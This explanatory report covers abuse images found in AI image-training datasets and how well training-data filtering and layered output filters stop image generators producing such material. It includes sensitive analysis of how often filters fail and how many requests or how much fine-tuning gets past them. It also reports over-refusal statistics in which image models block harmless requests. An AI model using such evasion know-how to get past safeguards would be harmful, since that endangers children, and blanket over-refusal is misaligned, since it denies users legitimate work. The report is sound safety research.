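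The third step also kept errors out of the fourth, because if a photograph of a toaster had passed as a match, the search for similar pictures would have returned more toasters. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view any abuse images, and they reported the links to NCMEC and C3P so that these organisations could have the pictures taken down.

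MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reproduces the study's counts for one segment of the collection. PhotoDNA first matched 27 entries. A search for similar pictures then found 2,773 more candidates, of which 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of those. The 88 matches came from 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

The study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. News reports gave totals ranging from "more than 1,000" to "thousands", mainly because some counted confirmed images and others suspected ones. The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries in the dataset.

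Thiel called the result a significant undercount. Hotlines' lists are incomplete, and LAION's estimates of sexual content, which guided the selection, were not very accurate. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, but the pictures might still have been online when developers downloaded them for training. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number could be two to five times what the team found, but described this as a gut feeling.

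Many of the pictures came from mainstream social media and adult video sites. Most large platforms check pictures for known abuse images when users upload them. Thiel pointed out that this misses images posted before a platform introduced the check, and images that hotlines added to their lists after they were uploaded.

### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the collection on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the study, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists only a day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

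If LAION had removed only the entries for abuse images from the list, anyone with the old version could have compared it with the new one and used the missing entries to find those images.

LAION (2024) released a cleaned version of the dataset, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after removing far more than the abuse images. C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, had supplied 16.2 million fingerprints of known images and links, and Thiel had supplied more. LAION compared these with fingerprints it had computed in early 2023, so it never had to open a suspect link. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported.

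LAION then removed tens of millions of other entries. One version of the new collection leaves out about 65 million entries (1.1%) that scored high for sexual content and had suspicious words in the caption. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries (3%), including most sexual images. The abuse links are mixed in with these removed entries, so people with old copies can safely use the new list to clean those copies. LAION also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

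LAION described 2,236 as an upper bound and argued that it refuted claims of many thousands of abuse images. As a count of working links to known images, 2,236 is probably too high, since hotlines try to get known images taken offline, and LAION estimated that about 1,228 of the links were dead. But the figure is not an upper bound on the total number of abuse images in the original collection. LAION used exact fingerprints, which miss altered copies of known images and every image that no hotline has recorded, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

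### The models already trained

Removing links from a list does not change a model that has already learned from the pictures. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm was in the models. By then, people had made thousands of new models from an early version of Stable Diffusion. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing any that lacked safety measures.

That early version stayed on Hugging Face until the end of August 2024. The company Runway removed it days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models.

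Stability AI responded to the study by saying that Runway had released the version in question, and that its own models were trained on a filtered part of LAION-5B. That filtering cannot have removed all sexual images from the earliest models' training data, because the models' documentation warned of adult material in it. In 2026, plaintiffs in a US class action alleged that Stability AI had trained its first model on explicit material and released it without adequate safeguards, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026).

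### Later discoveries

In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset that people had used to build safeguards. It contains more than 700,000 pictures, and researchers use it to train programs that detect nudity. The centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images that its staff knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful to minors. More than 120 of them showed victims whom the centre could identify or already knew.

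That is about one picture in 1,000, a far higher share than in LAION-5B, probably because the compilers had searched for nudity. The true share may be higher still, since C3P searched only for abuse images it already knew of. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of 50 works sampled, 13 had used the pictures themselves, so those researchers may have held abuse images without knowing it.

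Amazon reported by far the largest number. In a Bloomberg investigation republished as The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), the company said it sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports in 2025 about suspected abuse images in data it had collected for training. Amazon found the images by hash matching and said it removed them before training. None of the reports concerned AI-generated images, but they made up most of NCMEC's AI-related reports that year.

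It is not known how many real abuse images Amazon found. It had deliberately set a loose threshold, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives". Even a small error rate produces many false matches in a very large collection. For example, if a company scanned 10 billion pictures and wrongly matched one in 100,000, it would get 100,000 false matches. If abuse images were as common in that collection as the confirmed ones in LAION-5B, there would be only about 1,700 real ones, and fewer than 2% of the reports would be correct.

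Amazon also did not say where the pictures came from, except that nearly all of them were in data from outside sources. It said it did not have the details. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that Amazon had told NCMEC in 2024 to expect this. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn, in a reply included in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, that the reports did not include even the picture or its fingerprint. NCMEC could not trace the images or try to get them taken down, so the reports did little to help the children pictured.

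Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they too had found and reported suspected abuse images in training data. Meta and Anthropic said they searched for such images. Anthropic had reported none, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. NCMEC received only a handful of reports from all the companies other than Amazon. The number of reports also depends on how much a company scans and how loose its threshold is, so fewer reports do not show that these companies' data were cleaner.

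A lawsuit filed in August 2026 alleges that Elon Musk's company xAI trained its chatbot Grok on abusive images that Grok had generated, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. Hash matching will not catch generated images in training data unless a hotline has already recorded them.

### Are abuse images the reason models can produce more?

Before the study, researchers assumed that image models produced such material by combining what they had learned from legal pictures of children and of sexual activity between adults. Some coverage of the study suggested that this explanation was wrong. Courthouse News reported that the model "was instead trained on images of child sexual abuse".

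Thiel was more cautious, writing that the presence of abuse images does not necessarily have a drastic influence on a model's output beyond that of the model's ability to combine the concepts of children and sexual activity, though it "likely does still exert influence". Thorn's 2024 case study for Partnership on AI likewise lists both causes.

The main cause is probably that models combine what they learn from legal sexual images and from ordinary pictures of children. The study found 3,226 suspected abuse images, while LAION removed about 176 million entries, more than 50,000 times as many, to get rid of most sexual images. Ordinary pictures of children are also common on the web.

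But a small number of images can matter if they are repeated, because a model trained many times on the same picture is more likely to produce something that resembles it. Some abuse images appeared several times in LAION-5B, and pictures of the same victims were clustered together. The clearest risk is therefore that a model will reproduce a particular child's likeness, even if the abuse images add little to its general ability.

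The study does not show how large either effect is, because Thiel searched the training data and did not test how the pictures affected a model. The developers of Stable Diffusion did not use the whole collection, but the abuse images were in all three parts of it. Of the 1,714 matches that LAION found with Thiel's fingerprints, 788 were in the English-language part, 487 in the part with other languages and 439 in the part with no identified language. A developer who used any of these parts without further filtering could have downloaded abuse images.

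The direct test would be a comparison like OpenAI's for GLIDE, between a model trained with the abuse images and one trained without them, but the law forbids it.

If a model can produce abuse images by combining what it learned from sexual images and from images of children, it can still do so after a developer removes every known abuse image from its training data. Removing them is still worthwhile, because it keeps companies from copying pictures of real victims and training models on them. To limit what a model can do, Thiel suggested leaving out all sexual images or all images of children. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) describes a later study which found that removing images of children gives only limited protection.

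## 2024 to 2025: testing whether filtered training data prevents abuse images

In April 2024, ten AI companies committed to a set of child-safety principles that included a looser version of Thiel's proposal to leave either all sexual images or all images of children out of training data. The first thorough test of whether such filtering worked did not appear until December 2025. It found that removing most images of children made a harmless stand-in for abuse images harder to produce, but a dozen requests were still enough to produce one, and further training undid almost all of the effect.

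### The Safety by Design principles

The principles come from Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). All Tech Is Human is an organisation that promotes responsible technology. Staff from several companies helped to write the paper, including Stability AI, Hugging Face and Amazon's cloud business. "Safety by design" means building protections in from the start instead of adding them after harm has occurred. The paper has nine principles, three for each stage of a model's life:

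- **Develop.** Keep abuse material out of the training data, test whether the model can produce it (as far as the law allows), and mark the model's output so that investigators can recognise it as AI-generated.
- **Deploy.** Block abusive requests and results, assess models before hosting them, and publish child-safety information about each model.
- **Maintain.** Remove models and services made for abuse, invest in research, and keep abuse material off the company's platforms.

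Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed in April 2024, and Invoke joined in July, according to Thorn (2024). The list includes companies that keep their models on their own computers, companies that release open-weight models, and Civitai, a model-sharing website. Neither Midjourney nor xAI is on it.

The paper recommends that developers avoid sources known to contain abuse material and scan the data they collect with hash matching and classifiers, removing and reporting any abuse material they find. It also recommends against putting images of children and adult sexual content in the same training set.

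The separation measure calls only for "best efforts" and applies only to developers of open-source models. The paper gives no reason for excluding closed models, but hosted services have other safeguards. The principle that the companies signed is vaguer. It calls on them to "address the risk" of having both kinds of image in the data but does not specify how. Stability AI went further in *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, where it pledged to separate the two in the training data for its image, video and audio models.

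It is hard to tell how far the signatories have kept their promises. They agreed to publish progress reports, but Thorn notes that the companies supplied the data and that it did not verify them. Kale and colleagues looked for documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators and found it for nine. Only the documents for OpenAI's two Sora video models discussed abuse material. Google had signed the principles, but its documents for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no evaluation concerning children or sexual content. Companies may have safeguards that they don't describe, so these findings are evidence about their openness more than their safety.

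### Concept composition

The reason for separating the two kinds of image is that a model can combine things it has never seen together, an ability called concept composition. For example, a model that has seen penguins and bicycles only separately can draw a penguin on a bicycle. Users want this ability, and a generator without it could do little more than imitate its training pictures. But it also lets a model combine ordinary pictures of children with legal sexual images, so removing only the abuse images from the training data is not enough.

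Kale and colleagues demonstrated the effect with hair and glasses. They trained small diffusion models on low-resolution pictures of celebrities' faces. One group of 4,000 pictures showed blond people without glasses. The other group, whose size varied from 64 to 4,000 pictures, showed people with glasses who were not blond. The models could generate pictures of blond people with glasses, even though the training data contained none.

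The model produced the combination more often when it was trained on more pictures of glasses. When nobody specifically steered it towards the combination, about 0.1% of its output showed it after training on 750 pictures of glasses, and 1.5% after training on 1,000. In a second experiment, with black hair instead of blond, the team steered the model towards the combination. It then produced the combination about 9% of the time after training on only 64 pictures of glasses, and 27% of the time after training on 250.

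Preventing accidental outputs may therefore require removing far fewer examples of a concept than preventing deliberate misuse. A developer who checked only how often a filtered model produced the combination spontaneously could conclude that the filter had worked even though the model could still produce it on request. The experiment used small models and simple features, though, and Kale and colleagues leave open how the threshold changes in larger models.

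### Finding the children in a dataset

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the separation measure on image generators trained from scratch. OpenAI had left nearly all images of people out of GLIDE's training data, which is more than most developers would accept. In principle, removing either children or sexual content should be enough. The team chose to remove children because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". The images to be removed included paintings and sculptures of children and pictures showing only part of a child's body, since a model can learn from these too.

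A developer with billions of pictures can't pay people to check them all, so the team first compared more than 20 automatic detectors that looked for children by examining the picture, the caption or both. The team tested them on two hand-labelled collections. One had 10,000 general web pictures of people, of which 1,675 showed a child, and the other had 2,000 web pictures with faces, of which 237 did. The table gives the detector of each type that found the most children. A false alarm is a picture without a child that the detector flagged.

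| What the detector examined | General pictures: children found | General pictures: false alarms | Face pictures: children found | Face pictures: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 59% | 6% | 68% | 7% |
| Picture only | 88% | 11% | 86% | 7% |
| Both | 94% | 35% | 92% | 13% |

Combining captions with the image detector's results identified more images of children, because captions sometimes mention a child the detector missed. It also produced more false alarms, because either source alone was enough to classify an image as showing a child.

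A filter that finds 94% of the pictures showing children still misses many in a large collection. Suppose a developer has 2 billion pictures and 5% of them, or 100 million, show a child. The filter would leave 6 million of these in the training data. It would have to find 99.999% to leave only 1,000.

Accurate detection is also slow. The best detectors took between 0.17 and 7.5 seconds to check one picture, so checking 2 billion pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years. Developers can run many checks in parallel, but they have to pay for the computers. Creţu and colleagues could not afford to use the best detector on their own larger collection. They used another that found 87% of the children and took nine days on eight high-end processors.

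### How many requests it takes

No test can prove that a model will never produce a forbidden image, because nobody can try every request. Creţu and colleagues instead measured how many attempts a person would need. If each request succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that *n* independent requests all fail is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The measure of difficulty is the smallest *n* for which

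1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ α

where α is the level of certainty the person wants. The team set α at 0.95.

Suppose one request in four succeeds, so *r* = 0.25. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94.4% after 10 requests, just short of the target, and 1 − 0.75¹¹ = 95.8% after 11, so *n* = 11. A model that fails on three requests out of four therefore offers little protection against someone willing to try 11 times.

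The formula can also be used to estimate how good a filter would have to be on its own. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could aim to make success take a very long time, such as 20 years. At five seconds per attempt, 20 years is enough for about 126 million attempts. To meet that target, fewer than about one in 42 million requests could succeed.

### What the filtered models could still draw

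The team trained one pair of models on 2.3 million general web pictures and another on 34.3 million pictures with faces. In each pair, one model learned from the full collection and the other from a filtered copy. The team kept the settings, starting values and picture order as similar as possible, so differences within a pair should come from the filter. They trained only the denoising network from scratch and, as is usual in the industry, used a text encoder and image decoder already trained on other data.

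The researchers used "a child wearing glasses" as their proxy concept. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and how old they look. Raters recruited online judged the pictures on a seven-point scale, and a picture counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child with glasses.

Raters were significantly less confident about pictures from the filtered models than about those from the unfiltered ones, but the number of requests needed remained small.

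| | General web pictures | Pictures with faces |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a 95% chance of success, filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Success rate per request that this implies | 22–24% | 28–31% |
| Requests needed after an automated search for better wording | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age of the child, unfiltered model | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average apparent age of the child, filtered model | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |

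After adjusting for differences in the style and quality of the pictures, the researchers found that filtering made the children look more than seven years older, which matters for interpreting the counts. The gap was still over six years when they searched for better wording. One likely reason is that detectors miss teenagers more often than small children, so most of the children left in the data are older.

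A 15-year-old is still legally a child, so this doesn't make the filter a success. But it probably protected younger children more than the counts of 12 and 9 suggest. Some of the "successes" may also show young adults whom the raters took for teenagers, since people can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well in commercial models, which learn from billions of pictures. At a fixed detection rate, a larger collection leaves more pictures of children in the training data, and the model trained on the larger collection needed fewer requests. But their experiment does not isolate the effect of size. About 9,800 pictures of children remained in the general collection (roughly 0.6% of the remaining pictures) and about 519,000 in the larger face collection (roughly 2.1%). Both the number and the share were higher in the face collection,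 partly because the detector worked less well on it, and the subject matter also differed. If the share matters more than the number, an equally good filter could work just as well on a very large collection.

Further training undid the protection. Afterwards, one filtered model needed one more request than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no more. The children in the filtered models' images still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. Filtering also made no significant difference to whether a model could learn a particular child's likeness, although only five raters from the team's own circle judged those pictures.

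Better detection would not solve this. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested an existing model with a cartoon creature that first appeared after the model's training, so the training data could not have included it. Neither the creature's name nor 20 different descriptions produced a picture of it. After further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed the creature wearing glasses.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones. The evidence for open-weight models is strong, because even the perfect filter failed. The cartoon test is more encouraging than their conclusion suggests for hosted models, where the provider can prevent further training, because no request got past the perfect filter. But children are harder to keep out of a model than a new cartoon character. They look much like adults,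 whom the model still has to learn to draw, and no known detector finds them all.

### The harmless pictures that disappear

The filter removed about 27% of each collection, although only about 7% of the general pictures and 12% of the face pictures showed a child. In the general collection, roughly three-quarters of the pictures it removed did not show a child.

To see what abilities the models had lost, the researchers asked each one for 50 pictures of a playground, 50 of a woman and 50 of a mother. The model trained on filtered face pictures was worse at playgrounds. Every picture in its collection contained a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter had probably removed most of the playground pictures. The general model did not have this problem, probably because more than half of the pictures in its collection showed no people.

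Filtering did not make women or mothers harder to draw, but it changed how they looked. Mothers appeared older in images from both filtered models. The filtered face model also more often drew women and mothers as paintings or in other artificial styles.

The team then tried filters with fewer false alarms. In the face model, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more artificial. But in the general model, playgrounds became harder to draw and mothers looked more artificial. Some of this loss is unavoidable because pictures of children also teach a model about the places and people around them.

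A standard measure of image quality changed significantly in only two of the team's comparisons, so a developer who relied on that measure could easily overlook these losses. The losses are small next to the harm the filter is meant to prevent, but they give companies a commercial reason not to use it, especially if it doesn't stop determined users.

### Why filtering lasted longer in text models

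Filtering had looked more promising a few months earlier. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from text before training language models on it.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, 8–9% of the total. The milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the team saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

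The tests used biology exam questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the questions came without answer options to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. A few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

The two studies measured success differently, which explains part of the contrast. Suppose both models succeed one time in four. On a multiple-choice test with four options, that is no better than guessing, and a user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which guesses are right. But a user of an image generator can look at 11 pictures and keep one that worked, so an image model has to fail almost every time for its failures to provide protection.

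The material that the filters removed was also different. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies. For example, models trained without toxic text did not consistently resist further training better than other models. Drawing a child is closer to a general tendency than to precise knowledge, because much of what the model needs, such as faces, bodies and clothing, also appears in pictures of adults. Further training therefore has little to add.

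O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of further training is not very many in absolute terms, since someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good data to be the greater obstacle. Experts had spent over $200,000 on the specialised data and tests the team used. Ordinary pictures of children are not scarce, so the same obstacle does not protect an image generator.

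The text models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in the request. Image generators that edit uploaded photographs probably have a similar weakness, because a photograph of a child supplies much of what the filter removed. Removing sexual images from these systems' training data would make more sense than removing images of children.

### The case for filtering anyway

Removing abuse images from training data protects the real victims they show, and none of these results weakens the case for doing so. Creţu and colleagues tested a separate measure, removing ordinary pictures of children, which has different drawbacks.

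Removing ordinary pictures from the training data can also reduce accidents, in which someone asks for an innocent picture and gets a forbidden one. Such a person does not keep rewording the request until the model produces a forbidden picture. Thorn and All Tech Is Human list preventing accidents as one purpose of separating children from sexual content. Creţu and colleagues did not measure accidents, but the experiment with hair and glasses suggests that filtering reduces them sooner than it reduces deliberate successes.

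The test may understate or overstate how well filtering prevents abuse images. Glasses are a small addition to a face, whereas a sexual image involves the whole body, and children's bodies differ from those of adults. Sexual images of children might therefore be harder for a model to generate, in which case filtering would protect better than the test suggests. But filtering might also protect less well, because abuse images need not show a face and the raters' task depended on faces. Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because they believed the two would behave similarly, but acknowledge that they can't confirm it. Their models were also much smaller than commercial ones.

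They did not test the other way to separate the two kinds of images, which is to keep images of children and remove sexual images. This filtering would probably also miss some images, since Stability AI's filter for Stable Diffusion 2 reduced nudity without eliminating it. It would limit a general-purpose product less than removing children would, because most companies forbid sexual output but want their models to draw families and playgrounds.

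Filtering is most useful when a provider can also watch for repeated attempts. Suppose a hosted service detects 20% of abusive requests, independently of one another, and closes the account after the first detection. The chance of catching a user rises from 49% if they need three requests (1 − 0.8³) to 93% if they need 12 (1 − 0.8¹²). Creţu and colleagues point out that determined offenders can spread their attempts over several accounts, which would weaken this advantage. They tested filtering only on its own and left its value alongside other safeguards to future research.

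## 2024 to 2026: layered filters in hosted image services

A company that hosts its image generator can check every request, uploaded photograph and finished picture, whatever the model learned in training. OpenAI runs several checks in a row and publishes more figures about them than Google does. When OpenAI tested a 2026 model with requests that deliberately broke its rules, fewer than 1% of the resulting pictures both broke the rules and got past the filters. But the filters also block harmless requests, and outside researchers have found ways past all of them.

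### The path of a request

OpenAI described its basic sequence of checks in March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o. It has since changed some of the steps, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* explain. A request now passes through roughly these stages:

1. **Refusal.** The chat model can decline the request before the image generator starts. In the newer versions, separate safety models also check the text at this point.
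2. **Checks on the request and uploads.** A "safety reasoning model", trained to apply OpenAI's rules to both text and pictures, examines everything the user has supplied. Images 2.5 also has a check that considers the photograph and the request together, because an edit can be harmless for one photograph and abusive for another.
3. **Rewriting.** In "thinking mode", the model plans the picture before drawing it. OpenAI has trained it to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable one at this stage.
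4. **Generation.** The image model draws the picture.
5. **Check on the finished picture.** The safety reasoning model examines the result, and the user never sees a picture that it flags.
6. **Account action and reporting.** OpenAI bans anyone who tries to upload or generate child abuse images and reports them to NCMEC, the US hotline.

OpenAI also checks uploads for abuse images by comparing them with fingerprints of known images and using Thorn's classifier to look for new ones. In a letter about non-consensual intimate images, OpenAI wrote that it also compares uploads with fingerprints from Take It Down, an NCMEC service for people who want nude pictures of themselves as minors removed from the internet. Some business customers can get an exemption from this scan if they meet strict conditions.

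According to OpenAI, its staff review content only after a classifier has flagged it as possible abuse. Many people use the image models through other companies' apps. When flagged content comes from one of these apps, OpenAI tells the app's developer about the user and bans the app if the developer repeatedly fails to act.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes a similar mix of measures in less detail: filtered training data, further training with human feedback and filters in the finished product. It compares the model's image quality with that of rival products in nine tests but does not report how many forbidden requests the safeguards stop.

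### Special rules for pictures of children

When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, it did not let users edit photorealistic pictures of children. Users could still ask for a new photorealistic picture of a child if it followed the other rules. The restriction on editing protects real children in particular, since an edited photograph shows someone who exists.

To enforce the rule, OpenAI built a classifier that labels each upload as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. The classifier is supposed to use the "child" label if a picture shows both an adult and a child, and OpenAI set it to do the same in doubtful cases.

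In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier detected 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic pictures of children (its recall) and missed about 33. Of the pictures it labelled as children, 80% were children (its precision), so it mislabelled about 270 other images as children. It labelled only 78% of the adults correctly.

The precision would probably be lower in everyday use, because more than a quarter of the test images showed children. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 uploads do. At the same error rates, the classifier would label about 97 of them correctly and roughly 85 other pictures wrongly, so nearly half of its "child" labels would be mistakes. OpenAI deliberately accepted these mistakes. Failing to recognize a child removes one of the barriers to abusing that child's photograph, which is worse than annoying an adult who wants to edit a holiday picture.

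The ban on edits applied "at launch", and OpenAI said it would consider whether it could safely allow such edits later. The documents for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not repeat the ban. They mention several sets of tests for "higher-risk categories around minors" but give no results. OpenAI says the legal ban on testing models with abuse material makes its safeguards harder to validate.

Google's document lists child sexual abuse and exploitation first among forbidden content but has no separate rule for ordinary pictures of minors. Google DeepMind says it tests its image models for child safety but gives no results.

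OpenAI also excludes children under 13 from its products and tries to stop users it believes are under 18 from making some kinds of images that it allows adults to make.

### Why layers multiply, and when they don't

If filters make their mistakes independently, the share of forbidden requests that gets through all of them is the product of the shares that each one misses:

share let through = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃

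If three filters each missed 10% of prohibited content and their errors were independent, together they would let through 0.1% of it (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). A company could therefore build a strong defence from mediocre filters.

The calculation fails if the filters tend to miss the same requests. Suppose each filter still misses 10% of forbidden requests, but half of those misses come from one kind of request that gets past all three. Those requests make up 5% of all forbidden requests. The filters' other misses are independent, which adds about 0.01%. In total, about 5% of forbidden requests get through, fifty times what simple multiplication predicts, even though each filter's own miss rate is still 10%.

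Filters in a real service are likely to share some mistakes. Developers may train several filters on similar examples, and if a rule omits some kind of picture, every filter will omit it too. In OpenAI's service, the same safety reasoning model checks both what the user supplies and the finished picture, so one blind spot can affect both checks.

OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 can be used to check how far the multiplication holds. The company generated 3,112 pictures from requests written to produce forbidden content. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and 685 pictures broke the rules. OpenAI then scored two checks separately on those 685, one on the request and one on the picture. It repeated the test in thinking mode, where so few pictures broke the rules that it made more attempts. The last two rows of the table are calculated from OpenAI's counts.

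| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the check on the picture | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by the check on the request | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both checks | 27 | 58 |
| Misses expected if the checks were independent | 20 | 56 |
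| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the two checks together missed 27 pictures, about a third more than independent checks would have, though chance could explain part of that gap. In thinking mode, the number missed was very close to what independent checks would have missed. The two checks therefore complement each other well, probably because one checks words and the other checks a picture.

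Rewriting combined much less well with the filters. Thinking mode reduced the share of forbidden pictures from 22.0% to 6.7%. If the filters had still missed only 3.9% of those, as in standard mode, about 0.26% of all pictures would have got through. The actual figure was 0.84%, barely lower than without rewriting. Thinking mode seems to have mostly prevented pictures that the filters would have caught anyway, leaving those that were harder to detect.

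The true rates may also be somewhat worse than those in the table. If the automated grader and the filters overlook the same kinds of forbidden pictures, the grader will count those pictures as acceptable instead of recording them as misses.

### Block rates by type of content

For Images 2.5, OpenAI reported what happened to forbidden requests in each category. The table shows some of the results for Sunburst, one of the model's two versions.

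| Type of request | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Crime and other wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All requests | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Most requests for hateful or violent pictures produced a harmless picture that did not need blocking, so a low figure in the "blocked" column is not a sign of weak filters. Sexual requests seldom produced harmless pictures, so for those the service depends almost entirely on its filters.

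In the same test, Images 2.0 showed a forbidden picture for 1.64% of all requests and 2.07% of the sexual ones. Sunburst, the newer model, had lower rates, but none of the differences in this column was statistically significant. The percentages for sexual content fit a test with 193 sexual requests, in which case Images 2.0 failed four times and Sunburst once. The overall rate for Images 2.0 differs from the 0.87% in OpenAI's earlier test because the two tests used different sets of requests.

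Neither test shows how often ordinary users see forbidden pictures, because OpenAI wrote all the requests to try to elicit them. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the November announcement of the next model, reported that the company's image models produced 4 billion pictures a week. If one request in 10,000 were for a forbidden sexual picture and the filters worked as well as they did in the Sunburst test, about 2,000 forbidden pictures would still reach users each week.

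### Harmless requests that filters block

OpenAI published both the block rate and the rate of wrongful refusals for GPT-4o's image generator, measured with and without refusals by the chat model. A block rate means little on its own, because a filter that blocked every image would also block every harmful one.

| Source of the test requests | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, with chat refusals | Wrongful refusals, filters only | Wrongful refusals, with chat refusals |
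|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers trying to break the rules | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automatically generated conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Requests modelled on real use | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The chat model's refusals prevented about a third of the remaining unsafe results from the outside testers' requests, but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. The model's refusals made little difference to either figure for requests modelled on real use. Those requests also produced the most unsafe results, and OpenAI did not explain why.

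*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared five systems from different providers. A language model wrote requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, in nine categories such as violence, sexual content and privacy, and then turned each one into a harmful counterpart. The main test used 1,800 harmless requests and 1,785 harmful ones.

| System | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests with a safe outcome |
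|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's interface for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because a system sometimes accepts a harmful request and draws something harmless.

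Ordinary users experience different refusal rates from these. Among the harmless requests, the team kept only those that another AI model had often refused, so all of them were borderline. The team also left out disguised requests, so the figures for harmful requests cover only people who openly ask for what they want.

Cheng and colleagues found a strong correlation between safety and wrongful refusals, which they described as a fundamental trade-off. In their table, however, the developers' version of DALL-E 3 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than either Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro, which shows that a better filter can reduce the trade-off.

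The type of filter explains much of the pattern. FLUX1.1 Pro relied on checking finished pictures for explicit content. It refused 97% of harmful requests for violence, but also 87% of harmless ones, presumably because a battle in a game and a real killing can look alike. The check was almost useless for privacy requests, refusing 10% of harmful ones and 15% of harmless ones, because a picture can invade someone's privacy without looking explicit.

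DALL-E 3 also had a language model that checked the text, which often contains information that a picture can't show. The version for developers refused 55% of the harmful privacy requests and only 8% of the harmless ones. In ChatGPT, the same image model refused 93% of the harmful requests and 88% of the harmless ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters with stricter rules in ChatGPT because the general public uses it.

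All four hosted systems refused at least 98% of the harmful sexual requests, but they also refused 34% to 68% of the harmless requests in that category. Stable Diffusion's output checker, whose weaknesses had been known since the first version, refused only 17% of the harmful sexual requests.

DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro both refused more of the harmless requests about illegal activities than of the harmful ones, so the filters were evidently reacting to something other than harm. More generally, Cheng and colleagues attribute many wrongful refusals to sensitive words.

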